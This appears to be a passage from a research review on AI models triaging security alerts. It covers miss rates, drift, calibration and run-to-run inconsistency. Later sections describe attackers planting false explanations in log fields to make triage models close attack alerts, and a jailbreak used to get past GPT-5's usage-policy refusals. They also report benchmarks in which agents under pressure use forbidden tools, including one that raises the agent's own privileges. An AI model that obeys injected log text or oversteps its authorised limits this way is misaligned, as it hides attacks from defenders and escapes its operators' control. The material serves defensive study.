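That method had found 39 of the 73 attacks in the test, with 32.7 false alarms a day. Canale then added two of Google's models in turn. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cut false alarms to 2.7 a day and Gemini 4 cut them to 3.3, both reductions of about 90%. But Flash-Lite closed every alert for 17 of the 39 detected attacks, and Gemini 4 did so for 12. The share of all 73 attacks detected fell from 53% to 30% with Flash-Lite and 37% with Gemini 4.

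Every event these models cited was in the material they had received, and on real attacks more than half of the cited events belonged to the attack. The models often read the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. This mistake is easy to make in the simulation because some of its legitimate work looks like an attack.

More context helped somewhat. When Canale removed the tables that connect devices to owners and jobs to services, Flash-Lite's recall fell from 30% to 21%. Letting Gemini 4 investigate with tools reduced lost attacks from 12 to 9, but left 9.3 false alarms a day instead of 3.3.

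The alerts the model received mattered more. In one simulated period, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks when it triaged alerts from the method described above, and 67% when it triaged alerts from the method that links people, devices and services. Each left 3.3 false alarms a day. The linked method finds more attacks before triage, and it tends to raise several alerts for each one, so wrongly closing one alert is less likely to lose the attack.

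Canale's recommended system uses those linked alerts and has a policy gate that sends the riskiest ones straight to analysts. Over three simulated periods, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained events from an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that reached an analyst. In three new periods, however, Gemini 4 closed every alert for four attacks.

### Why other tests give better results

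Other researchers have reported much lower miss rates. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIABench, a test that gives a model an alert and a recording of the network traffic around it. On 100 alerts, half of them real attacks, OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 98% of the time, catching 48 of the 50 attacks and raising no false alarms. On a second set of 35 alerts, it caught four of the five attacks and again raised no false alarms.

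*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that Amazon Web Services built for its own cloud. The researchers replayed attacks based on 129 patterns from past incidents to produce 794 cases, in which the agent had to search the cloud's logs itself. It caught 97.1% of the attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the harmless alerts. The researchers compare these rates with 85–90% and 70–80% for experienced human analysts, but the human figures come from general SOC records, not from analysts working on the same cases.

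The next table puts these results beside the earlier ones. All the error rates are per alert or test case.

| Test | Model | Who finds the evidence | Share that are attacks | Attacks dismissed | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT-BENCH, Direct-Prompt | GPT-4.1 | Agent | 18% | 40% | 0.1% |
| ALERT-BENCH, AIDA | GPT-4.1 | Agent | 18% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Canale's simulation | Gemini 4 | Supplied | 57% | 36% | 10% |
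| SIABench, 100 alerts | GPT-5 | Supplied | 50% | 4% | 0% |
| SIR-Bench | Not named | Agent | 60% | 3% | 27% |

Canale's models were given the evidence and still closed many attacks, while the Amazon agent had to find its own and closed few, so supplying the evidence does not explain the difference by itself. How clean the evidence is probably matters more. Jajodia and colleagues separated attack traffic from ordinary traffic before recording it, so the model mainly had to recognise which kind it had, whereas the two are mixed in a working network. The same models also did much worse on longer investigations. GPT-5 answered every question correctly in only 5 of 25 incidents, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in 8. One common reason was that an early mistake, such as failing to extract a malicious file, made the answers that depended on it wrong.

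Newer models do better when the test stays the same. On the 100 alerts in SIABench, accuracy rose from 75% with the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini to 98% with GPT-5. But Gemini 4, which is newer than GPT-5, closed more than a third of the attack alerts in Canale's simulation, while the older GPT-4.1 missed very few inside AIDA. A newer model can also bring new problems. Some security tasks triggered usage-policy errors in GPT-5, so Jajodia and colleagues had to use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, to finish the test.

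The high base rates in these tests make a model's false alarms look less serious, though they do not directly change the share of attacks it catches. In the earlier example of a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them real, an agent with the Amazon agent's error rates would escalate nine or ten of the real alerts along with more than 2,600 harmless ones. GPT-5 raised no false alarms on 80 harmless alerts across both sets, but a model that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless alerts in the long run could get the same result by chance. At that rate, the same SOC would get more than 350 false alarms a day.

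The Amazon agent may have correctly dismissed 69% of harmless alerts, rather than the reported 73%. Begimher and colleagues count 85 false alarms overall, but the false alarms they list for each type of attack add up to 100.

Some of the remaining difference comes from how readily each system escalates. The Amazon agent was weakest on alerts about malicious files, because its logs record requests to cloud services, not what happens inside a machine. It still caught 96% of those attacks, but it escalated more than half of the harmless alerts. When there was little evidence, it tended to escalate the alert, whereas the approaches in ALERT-BENCH tended to close it.

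No system kept both missed attacks and false alarms low when the test included many harmless alerts designed to resemble attacks. In Canale's test, Gemini 4 closed most of the false alarms but also a third of the attack alerts. In the Amazon team's test, the Amazon agent kept nearly all the attack alerts but also escalated a quarter of the harmless ones. AIDA and GPT-5 kept both errors low on tests where attacks were easier to tell apart from ordinary activity.

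## New attacks, drift and misleading evidence

A test measures how a system handles the attacks and ordinary activity included in that test. Once the system is in use, attackers try things nobody tested, harmless programs change, and attackers write some of the text it uses as evidence. Any of these can make the system miss attacks that its test results suggest it would catch. Training a model on past cases can make this worse.

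### Attacks that nobody tuned for

Canale wrote 16 of the simulation's 26 attack types before tuning the detection rules and the other ten afterwards. The later ten serve as held-out attack types, which a developer keeps out of training and tuning to see how a system handles new attacks. The table shows the share of attacks each system detected.

| System | 16 types known during tuning | Ten types written later |
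|---|---|---|
| Correlation rules with exceptions for harmless activity | 85% | 22% |
| Combined signals from tuned rules and baselines | 90% | 22% |
| The same signals, shared across linked people, devices and services | 97% | 30% |
| Canale's recommended system, with Gemini 4 | 88% | 17% |

The linked method did best in the earlier comparison, finding 71% of all attacks. It found 97% of attacks of familiar types and 30% of attacks of new types, so the overall figure is a poor guide to either. A team that tests only with attacks it already knows would get a result near 97%. Gemini 4 did not change the last row, because a triage model can't catch an attack that never raised an alert.

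Novelty may not explain the whole gap, since the later attack types could also be harder to detect. They include the bulk copying for which no detector had a baseline. Adding the missing baselines raised the recommended system's detection rate from 61% to 69% of all attacks. But Canale wrote these baselines after seeing the gap, so the improvement is weak evidence of how well the system would detect the next new attack.

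In *VX-One*, Santillana (2026) tested detection of new attacks more directly by removing one family of attacks at a time from the training data and testing on that family. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless event. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On one public dataset of network traffic, Santillana's small neural network had an AUC of at least 0.85 on all nine unseen families. On another, its AUC was 0.97 for password guessing and 0.98 for web attacks, but only 0.43 for port scans, in which an attacker tries many of a network's entry points to see which are open.

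A single connection from a scan looks much like an ordinary one, and the network examined connections one at a time. That is only part of the explanation, because a tree-based method scored 0.83 on the same scans. When Santillana put labelled scans back into the training data, the neural network reached 0.99. The connections therefore contained enough information to detect the scans, but the network could use it only after training on labelled examples.

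The network's confidence scores also gave little warning of these failures. On the second dataset, it classified an average of 94.5% of the events in each unseen family as normal traffic, usually with near-total confidence. Even when Santillana accepted only answers with at least 99% confidence, just 17.8% of these events would have gone to a person for review.

Detectors trained on a single type of attack can be even worse at finding other types. *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* (2026) reports tests of four detectors on attacks against a car's internal network. Three found at least 98% of the attacks they had trained on, while the fourth found only 1%. On the other attack types, recall was below 4% in ten of the twelve combinations of detector and attack type, and never above 24%.

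In *Jev-IDS* (2026), Gemini found fewer novel network attacks than a random forest, a much simpler method, even though language models are trained on text about many attacks. Gemini found 69% of them without any labelled examples, and examples of other attacks barely changed that. With examples, it found between 0% and 7% of novel attacks in which an outsider gains access to a machine. The random forest found 91% to 100% of all novel attacks. In the condition where it found every one, only 60% of what it flagged was an attack, so some of that success came from flagging too much.

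### When harmless data changes

Drift can begin with ordinary activity, even when attackers change nothing. Canale trained MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a program, on malicious and harmless Windows software. With a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless programs, it caught 99.9% of the malware. Canale then tested it against harmless programs built with a toolchain (the set of tools that turns source code into a finished program) that was absent from the training data. At every false-alarm target of 1% or below, MalConv now caught no malware.

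The detector gave 18% of the unfamiliar harmless programs a score above 0.999. To keep false alarms to 1%, the threshold has to be higher than the scores of 99% of harmless programs, and no malware scored above that threshold. No threshold could therefore catch malware and stay within the 1% limit, even though the AUC was still high at 0.958.

MalConv had learned to recognise toolchains as well as malware. A model that used structural features of the files, such as their headers, still caught 99.2% of the malware in the same test. But structural features can also be misleading. In Canale's macOS data, 65% of the malware from the training period used a format that packs versions for two kinds of processor into one file, and none of the harmless programs did. A header-based model scored an AUC of 0.999 in validation, but its AUC fell to 0.54 in the newest two weeks, when only 17% of the malware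 used that format.

These errors can overwhelm the next stage of analysis. Suppose one new program in 1,000 is malicious and MalConv sends suspicious ones to a sandbox, an isolated machine for running them safely. By Canale's figures, the sandbox would receive about 0.2% of new programs while the software mix is familiar and about 30% after a switch to the unseen toolchain.

Harmless change can also hide an attack from a detector that has no trained model. In the simulated company, one useful signal is a program that nobody there has run before. When staff installed 300 new harmless programs a day, recall on attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. It fell because the detector discounts rules that fire often, and a rule that fires 300 times a day keeps only about 3% of its original score. A malware classifier working alone found 95% of these attacks, but it raised 57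 to 539 false alarms a day when the toolchain changed as well.

Some changes had little effect. A product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday together increased false alarms from the method that weights signals by rarity from 30 to 35 a day. Moving a detector to another organisation's network is a much larger change. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes earlier work in which four classifiers were nearly perfect on one network dataset and no better than chance on others.

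AI agents that investigate attacks also depend on which logs an organisation keeps. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models reconstructed attacks to investigate, first with all the logs and then with only those from individual machines. The share of attacker actions that the models supported with enough cited evidence fell by 1.6 percentage points. However, 35.5% of the actions they had supported before lost that support, even though the remaining logs still contained enough evidence. Gains on other actions must have offset most of the loss. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, but an operator who looked only at the average would see almost no change.

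### Why calibration can fail before ranking

A detector can keep ranking malicious files above harmless ones after its thresholds and stated probabilities have become inaccurate. Canale showed this with BODMAS, a timestamped collection of malicious and harmless Windows files. A model trained on the first three months kept an AUC of at least 0.9986 over the next eleven. But the threshold Canale had set for a 0.1% false-alarm rate produced a rate of 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. For a company that checks 10,000 harmless files a day, false alarms would rise from 10 a day to as many as 62.

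Such a change barely affects AUC because AUC averages over every pair of one malicious and one harmless file. The extra false alarms in the worst month came from about 0.5% of the harmless files. Even if all of those had scored higher than every malicious file, AUC would have dropped by only about 0.005. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless files that score above the threshold, so a small shift in their scores can multiply it.

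Stated probabilities can also become wrong when the base rate changes. Suppose a model learns from data in which half the alerts are attacks, and it correctly gives one alert a 90% chance of being an attack, or odds of 9:1. In a SOC where only 1% of alerts are attacks, the odds before looking at the evidence are 1:99 instead of 1:1, so the odds for the same alert fall from 9:1 to 9:99, a probability of about 8%. If the model still reports 90%, it is badly calibrated. Its ranking is as good as before, because the change in base rate multiplies every alert's odds by the same factor and so doesn't change their order.

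Real drift rarely changes only the base rate. Santillana measured the average gap between the detectors' stated confidence and how often they were right. The gap was at most 0.001 when the training and test data came from the same days. It was 0.39 to 0.45 when the detectors trained on earlier days and were tested on a later one, which included a family of attacks absent from training. Ranking also got worse, and AUC fell from almost 1 to 0.73 for Santillana's network and 0.64 for the tree-based method. To catch 95% of the attacks, the tree-based method would have had to flag all the harmless traffic.

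Operators often plan to send low-confidence cases to a person, which depends more on the order of the confidence scores than on their exact values. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) tested this on Android malware over 30 months, with classifiers that received new labelled examples every month. The classifier that was best at detecting malware never had the most reliable confidence ranking. For most classifiers, setting aside the least confident cases made the results on the remaining cases worse. Standard recalibration can't fix this, because it changes the confidence values but keeps their order.

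How quickly a detector's performance declines depends on the data. Every method that Herzog and colleagues tested got worse over time on their main dataset, but there was no monthly decline on two others. On the BODMAS dataset, malware from families absent from training grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The model caught 70% to 96% of the malware from these new families, compared with 97% to 99% from known families.

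Retraining the BODMAS model every month kept the false-alarm rate below 0.2% in all but one month. But retraining needs correct labels, and *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that these usually arrive after a significant delay. Until they arrive, a team can't directly measure how many mistakes the old model is making.

### Evidence that the attacker writes

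An accurate log can still mislead its reader, because an attacker can choose some of the text it records. A web server, for example, records the address a visitor requests, and the visitor chooses that text. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) makes the same point about cloud storage, where whoever creates or requests an object chooses the name that appears in the log. A provider that records such text faithfully will pass an attacker's words to everyone who reads the log, including a language model.

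Protecting the logs from tampering does not solve this. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025), which uses language models to detect intrusions, assumes that nobody has altered the logs, as much earlier work does. *NLLog* (2026) makes a more precise assumption, that the attacker can't disable or rewrite the logging system but can choose values, such as file names, that the system records.

An attacker could use such text to give the triage model an order, or to offer an innocent explanation for the activity. Canale tried both on the two Gemini models, which were already instructed to treat every field as untrusted data. Crude orders had almost no effect. When Canale put them in every field the attacker could write to, Flash-Lite closed one attack because of the text and kept three that it would otherwise have closed, while Gemini 4 closed none.

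Plausible explanations worked better. Without manipulation, Flash-Lite closed 19 of the 46 attacks in this test. Of the other 27, it closed 22% after one explanation, 37% within four attempts and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 attacks without manipulation. Of the other 24, it closed 17% after one explanation, and three more attempts did not raise that figure. A policy gate reduced the final figures from 56% to 30% for Flash-Lite and from 17% to 8% for Gemini 4.

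The comparison somewhat favours the explanations, because they could change after each failure while the orders were fixed. The first-attempt results are therefore the fairest to compare with the orders. For Gemini 4 that means only four attacks, and its verdicts can vary between identical runs. More than 80% of attempts also backfired, leading the model to call the activity malicious. An attacker who has to keep trying would give the defenders more to notice.

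An attacker's false explanation is hard to defend against because it looks like the evidence a good analyst wants. Emergency work and routine maintenance are the legitimate causes of many alerts. A model that ignored all these explanations would escalate far more harmless activity, so it has to check them against a source the attacker can't write to.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) found a similar pattern with GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, on synthetic logs. Direct orders never made the model label a malicious entry harmless. False claims of authority made it mislabel 68% of malicious entries when it had no special protection, and 15% when its instructions marked the log fields as untrusted. Also restricting the model to a few fixed answers raised the figure to 33%, so adding defences does not always help.

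Summaries were easier to manipulate than verdicts. In the worst case, 96% of unprotected summaries left out the attack, played it down or suggested that no action was needed. They rarely included an explicit statement that the activity was harmless, so a team that monitored only the model's verdicts would miss the problem. The strongest defence that Pandey and Bhujang tried cut the average success rate of manipulation from 26.6% to 11.8% across all tasks and types of manipulation.

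*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher rate: without added defences, attacks misled three production models in 83.4% of cases on average. Some of the attacks aimed to raise false alarms or extract information rather than hide an intrusion, so the figure isn't a rate of missed attacks. Combining input filters, firmer instructions and output checks reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still succeeded. Canale's models had protective instructions from the start, which may account for part of the difference.

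The design of the surrounding system can limit the damage even when a false explanation misleads the model. Canale repeated the test on the recommended system, and all seven attacks stayed in the analysts' queue. Gemini 4 twice closed the alert that contained the false explanation, but each attack had another alert that contained no text from the attacker. Seven attacks is a small sample, and an attack that raised only one alert would not have this protection.

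### Training that makes a model close more alerts

One possible fix for a triage model's mistakes is to train it on past alerts. Canale tried this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, leaving the ten later attack types out of the training data. The model first went through supervised training, learning from alerts labelled with the correct answers. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which it produced eight answers to each alert, a program scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

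The program used the scoring scheme described earlier, which makes a missed attack only 1.5 times as bad as a needless review. If we ignore the smaller part of the score for citing evidence, closing an alert scored better on average than sending it to a person for review whenever the chance of an attack was below 40%. Calling the alert malicious earned 1 point if right and lost 0.5 if wrong, and was the best choice when the chance of an attack was above 50%. Review was therefore the best choice only in the very narrow range between 40% and 50%.

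After one round of supervised training, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts of unseen types and 11% of those of familiar types. Canale then ran reinforcement learning six times from that starting point. Every run increased wrong closures, to between 43% and 86% for unseen types and between 14% and 34% for familiar ones. The share of false alarms the model closed also rose, from 89% to between 94% and 99%, so it had become more likely to close alerts of every kind. A second round of supervised training instead cut wrong closures to 13% for unseen types and 2% for familiar ones, and the model still closed 89% of false alarms.

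The reward may have taught the model to close any alert that seemed less than 40% likely to be an attack. It would then make the most mistakes on unfamiliar attacks, because those would seem least likely to be real. Canale presents this as a hypothesis that the experiments could not test directly. The model's answers don't reveal its estimate of that likelihood, because it states 90% confidence every time, a habit it learned from supervised examples that all used that figure. The habit also made the policy gate's confidence limit useless.

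Canale tried raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 point to 5, which lowers the break-even probability from 40% to about 15%. Wrong closures of unseen types fell from 57% to 43% in one pair of runs but rose from 68% to 70% in the other. The training method may have cancelled much of the change, because it rescales the rewards within each group of eight answers by their average and spread. If a group contains only closures and reviews of an attack, the rewards take only two values, and rescaling gives the same result whether the penalty is 1 point or 5.

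There are other reasons not to blame reinforcement learning in general. Of the 83 alerts of unseen types, 56 came from one kind of attack, the use of emergency access without an emergency. Few of the training alerts had any effect on training, because in most groups all eight answers earned the same reward. When Canale included every attack type in the training data, a single run of reinforcement learning reduced wrong closures from 27% to 16%.

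## Different answers to the same question, and behaviour under pressure

A language model can keep an alert open on one run and close it on the next, even when neither the model nor the evidence has changed. Canale found such a case while testing attackers' false explanations. The model closed the alert for one attack only when Canale scored the attack a second time, with no false explanation in it, so a single test of that attack would have counted as a success.

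### Why identical input can produce different output

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The software running the model then usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If "benign" has a probability of 60% and "malicious" 40% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

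Temperature zero removes the randomness of sampling, but the scores can still vary. Computers round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The chips that run language models keep more digits, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that 16-bit number formats have larger rounding errors than the 32-bit format.

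The order of the additions can change because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how it splits up the sums. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still give a different result when the same request is processed in another batch. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that hosted models are not repeatable mainly because server load, and therefore batch size, varies. The verdict on an alert can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

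These numerical differences are tiny and usually change nothing. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, a change in the last digit can reverse their order, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so one reversal can lead to a different argument and a different verdict. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation across several chips, models and batch sizes, and found that it was significant for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible for those near 0 or 1. If the same holds for verdicts, those on borderline alerts are the most likely to change.

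A short check can easily miss the problem. In Canale's study, a repeated run of the triage stage at temperature zero gave identical verdicts on all 169 alerts, but Canale also reports that Gemini 4 with reasoning is not deterministic at that setting. Even if 1.8% of verdicts changed between runs, a sample of 169 alerts would show no changes about one time in twenty. In the earlier example of a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, that rate would mean 180 changed verdicts a day.

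The temperature setting may also be unavailable or have less effect than expected. Rabanser and colleagues could not set it for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Mehta (2026) found in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* that Gemini 3 Pro repeated itself in more than 99% of runs at a temperature of 0.7 until he changed a second sampling setting. In a small test at temperature zero that ran 20 questions five times each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same steps every time. GPT-5 averaged 1.4 different sequences of steps per question, and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3.

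Operators who run their own models can make outputs repeatable if they accept slower inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that makes results independent of batch size, with an average slowdown of about 34%. Identical input then gets the same answer each time, even if that answer is wrong. This helps an investigator who needs to reproduce a past decision. It helps less with daily triage, because the next alert will have a different time or user name.

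A provider can also change a product's behaviour by updating the model or its hidden instructions without changing the product's name. To an operator, such an update looks much like ordinary variation between runs. The operator can tell them apart only by having measured that variation beforehand on a fixed set of alerts. Hardware changes can have similar effects. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) summarises earlier work in which the type and number of chips affected reasoning models' answers and accuracy, even without random sampling.

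### How an early search changes the investigation

Small differences can grow when an agent chooses its own searches, because each result influences the next choice. Mehta gave four models 200 questions that required facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, using tools to search, read and submit an answer. Depending on the model, the ten attempts at a question followed an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions. The document collection never changed, so the variation came from the models.

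Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on about half the questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. Llama was right 72% of the time where its runs split early and 86% where they split later. Harder questions may cause both early splits and wrong answers, but Mehta also found that the first search largely determined the path. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) also found early splits across six models, with 60% of first divergences in the first two steps. Behaviour was less consistent on ambiguous tasks, and ambiguity affected one of the paper's two measures more than the choice of model did.

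In a working SOC, the search results can change too. The same search may return nothing at 10:00 and find a late-arriving log at 10:05. The situation itself can also change during an investigation. *HESP* (2026), a study of agents that must decide when to stop investigating an alert, therefore judges each verdict against the cause in effect when the agent gives it.

### Measuring consistency

The simplest measure of consistency is the flip rate, the share of cases on which repeated runs disagree. *ALLMTS* (2026) reports it for a model that judged how urgently 50 patients needed care, with ten runs per patient. When the model could search the web, its answer changed between runs for 13 patients, a flip rate of 26%.

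A system with a low flip rate may still be wrong about some cases every time, so operators also need to know what share of cases it gets right every time. In the same study, two methods based on medical guidelines had almost the same average agreement between runs, at 97.4% and 97.0%. The first was right on all ten runs for 47 of the 50 patients. The second was right on all ten for only 43, and it misjudged one patient on every run.

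If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* and its runs are independent, the probability that all *k* runs succeed is *p*^*k*. An agent that is right 95% of the time would therefore complete ten runs without a mistake only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Its consistency score, using the formula described earlier, (2*p* − 1)², would be 0.81.

The formula needs the success rate for each task, and an average over many tasks can be badly misleading. An agent that always succeeds on 95% of tasks and always fails on the rest has the same average as the one above, but gets 95% of tasks right on all ten runs. Real agents tend to fall between these two cases. Mehta cites a test of the older model GPT-4o in simulated customer service, where it succeeded on 60% of single attempts and on all eight attempts for 25% of tasks. If every attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, the second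 figure would be below 2%, so the failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks.

Begimher and colleagues ran the Amazon agent on SIR-Bench ten times over two weeks. They reported that it missed an average of 14 out of 475 attacks, with results varying by 1–3 percentage points (one standard deviation). This average doesn't show whether the agent missed the same attacks each time. The share of attacks that it caught all ten times could be anywhere from 71%, if the 140 misses were all on different attacks, to about 97%, if it missed nearly the same ones in every run.

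High overall agreement can also come mostly from easy cases. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), an AI agent ran ten identical scans of Pillow, an image-processing library, to look for security flaws. The agent gave the same verdict in all ten scans on 93.1% of the 8,115 pieces of code it had picked out as possible flaws, and changed between "buggy" and "false positive" on 6.3%. But only 15.8% of the reported flaws that rested on a single verdict appeared in every scan, compared with 73.0% of those with several supporting verdicts. Three scans together found about three-quarters of everything the ten scans reported, so a team that scanned once would have seen an incomplete list that depended partly on chance.

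Failed answers need counting as well. In *From Noise to Signal* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS 20B judged the same 75 sets of security logs three times. In each run, more than 60% of its answers were invalid because they did not follow the required format. Among the valid answers, recall fell from 94.1% (16 of 17 attacks) in the first run to 84.2% (16 of 19) and 81.8% (18 of 22) in the next two. Each run's recall covers a different group of attacks, so part of the drop may come from which answers happened to be valid. *HESP* avoids this problem by counting timeouts and malformed answers as failures.

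A system should also give the same answer when someone words the question differently. For the rewording test described earlier, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction. The results varied substantially between models, and the newest models generally showed modest improvements. In a SOC, two detection rules may describe the same activity in different words. In a war game, a staff officer who asks for a recommendation once would not know whether slightly different wording would have produced the opposite advice.

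### When different runs make the same mistake

Repeating an investigation helps only if the runs make different mistakes. ALERT-BENCH, the test of investigations described earlier, gives some evidence on this because five approaches examined the same alerts with the same model. The best single approach caught 59.6% of the 225 attack alerts. Between them, the five approaches caught 88.4%, and all five missed the remaining 26.

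If the five approaches' errors had been independent, only about nine attack alerts would have been missed by all five, and about four would have been caught by all five. The actual numbers were 26 and 32, so some alerts were hard for every approach and others were easy for all of them. Tsegai and colleagues report that 20 of the 26 came from the scan for weaknesses in WordPress. Each approach ran only once per alert, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of using a different method from that of trying again.

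An operator could escalate an alert whenever any of the five approaches recommended it. This would catch the 88.4%, but it would also escalate 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 14%. In the SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, that would be about 1,400 false alarms.

Majority voting reduces false alarms but can increase missed attacks, because it makes the agent's usual answer more likely even when that answer is wrong. If an agent has a 60% chance of missing a particular attack on each independent run, a majority vote of three runs has a 65% chance of missing it. In ALERT-BENCH, a vote of three investigations caught slightly fewer attack alerts than a single investigation of the same kind.

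Mehta's results show that agreement between runs is more useful for deciding which answers to trust. The table compares a single run, the majority answer of three runs, and the answers that all three gave.

| Model | Single run correct | Majority of three correct | Correct when all three agree | Questions on which all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
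| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting added at most two points. Accepting only unanimous answers added 6 to 14 points for three of the models, although about 12% of those answers were still wrong. It hardly helped Gemini. Claude was the most consistent model but also had the most persistent errors, with 61% of its wrong answers coming on questions where it took nearly the same path every time, compared with 25% of Llama's.

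Agreement between runs was still a better warning of failure than the models' own confidence. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, agreement scored 0.65 to 0.74 for the three models in that comparison, while stated confidence scored 0.48 to 0.55. But three runs cost three times as much as one, and the models' answers differed between runs on 35–46% of the questions, which someone else would then have to answer. Routine harmless alerts might produce much more agreement, but Mehta's questions can't show whether they would.

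### Testing pressure one condition at a time

"Pressure" is too vague to test until someone specifies what makes the task harder. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) uses the word for a situation where an agent has fewer and fewer permitted ways to finish its task while the consequences of failure become more serious, and explicitly not for a psychological state. Operators can create such situations with conditions such as deadlines, failed tools and long sessions, then measure whether accuracy falls or the agent breaks its rules.

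**Failed tools.** Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and most models performed almost as well as before. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) used simulated scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping tasks, and found that tool failures reduced performance more steeply than rewording did. The two results may reflect different kinds of failure. If each call fails independently 20% of the time, an agent that tries three times will fail less than 1% of the time. But if a log server stays down, retrying won't help, and the agent has to report that it could not finish.

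**Deadlines and high stakes.** *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would accept failing a task rather than use a tool they had been warned against. Each of its 5,874 scenarios gave the model a task and two simulated tools that could complete it, and explicitly warned it against one of the tools and its harmful consequences. The permitted tool always returned an error. Messages then applied one of six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, financial pressure and scarce resources, at increasing levels.

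All four models the paper highlights chose the forbidden tool more often under pressure, and every kind of pressure had this effect. OpenAI's o3 did so least, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score reached 79.0%. The models date from 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The test measures only which tool a model chooses, so it can't show whether a deadline would make a triage agent misread the evidence.

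Jiang and Tang built similar conflicts into their main experiments. In one, company policy prohibits flights but the user can meet a deadline only by flying, so the correct response is to refuse. They found that agents broke rules to finish such tasks, and that stronger reasoning made this worse because the models justified the violation. An analyst persuaded by an agent's explanation might therefore overlook that the action was forbidden.

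**Long sessions.** In a preliminary experiment, Jiang and Tang extended travel-planning sessions beyond 50 steps, compared with 10 to 20 in standard tests of this kind, with no human correction. The agents satisfied fewer of their constraints, and the decline was greater for explicit requirements, such as a budget, than for common-sense ones. Adding unreliable tools had a similar effect. The decline in longer sessions could simply reflect the greater number of steps. With a constant 1% chance of breaking a rule at each step, an agent would break at least one in 14% of 15-step sessions and 39% of 50-step sessions. Comparing the violation rate per step early and late in the session would show whether agents also become more error-prone as it continues.

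In ALERT-BENCH, the approach with the lowest limit on tool calls, three, caught the most attacks. This is weak evidence that low limits are safe, because the approaches also differed in how they reasoned, and each used fewer calls on average than its limit allowed. A direct test would give the same agent the same alerts under several limits and count how often it closed an alert because it had run out of calls.

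**Contradictory evidence.** Liu and Gao's experiment with falsified notes about code, described earlier, tested the effect of contradictory evidence. The harm depended on whether the notes were falsely reassuring or falsely alarming, so a test for triage agents should include misleading evidence of both harmless and malicious activity.

### Acting outside the authorised scope

The most serious kind of unpredictability is an agent taking an action that nobody authorised. Wrongly closing an alert is also serious, but operators know a triage agent can close alerts, so they can plan for that mistake. An agent that changes permissions or contacts an outside system without authorisation can cause damage where nobody is watching for it.

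In one *PropensityBench* example close to security work, an agent needs access to logs, and one available tool gets it by forcibly raising the agent's own privileges. Sehwag and colleagues tested such tools under names that revealed the danger and under harmless names, such as one that refers only to enabling direct log access. The tools' functions and the warnings about them stayed the same. With harmless names, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 59.3% for choosing forbidden tools, up from 15.8%. The model seems to have relied heavily on the names, so even if it avoids forbidden tools in one company's system, it may not avoid them in another that labels its tools differently.

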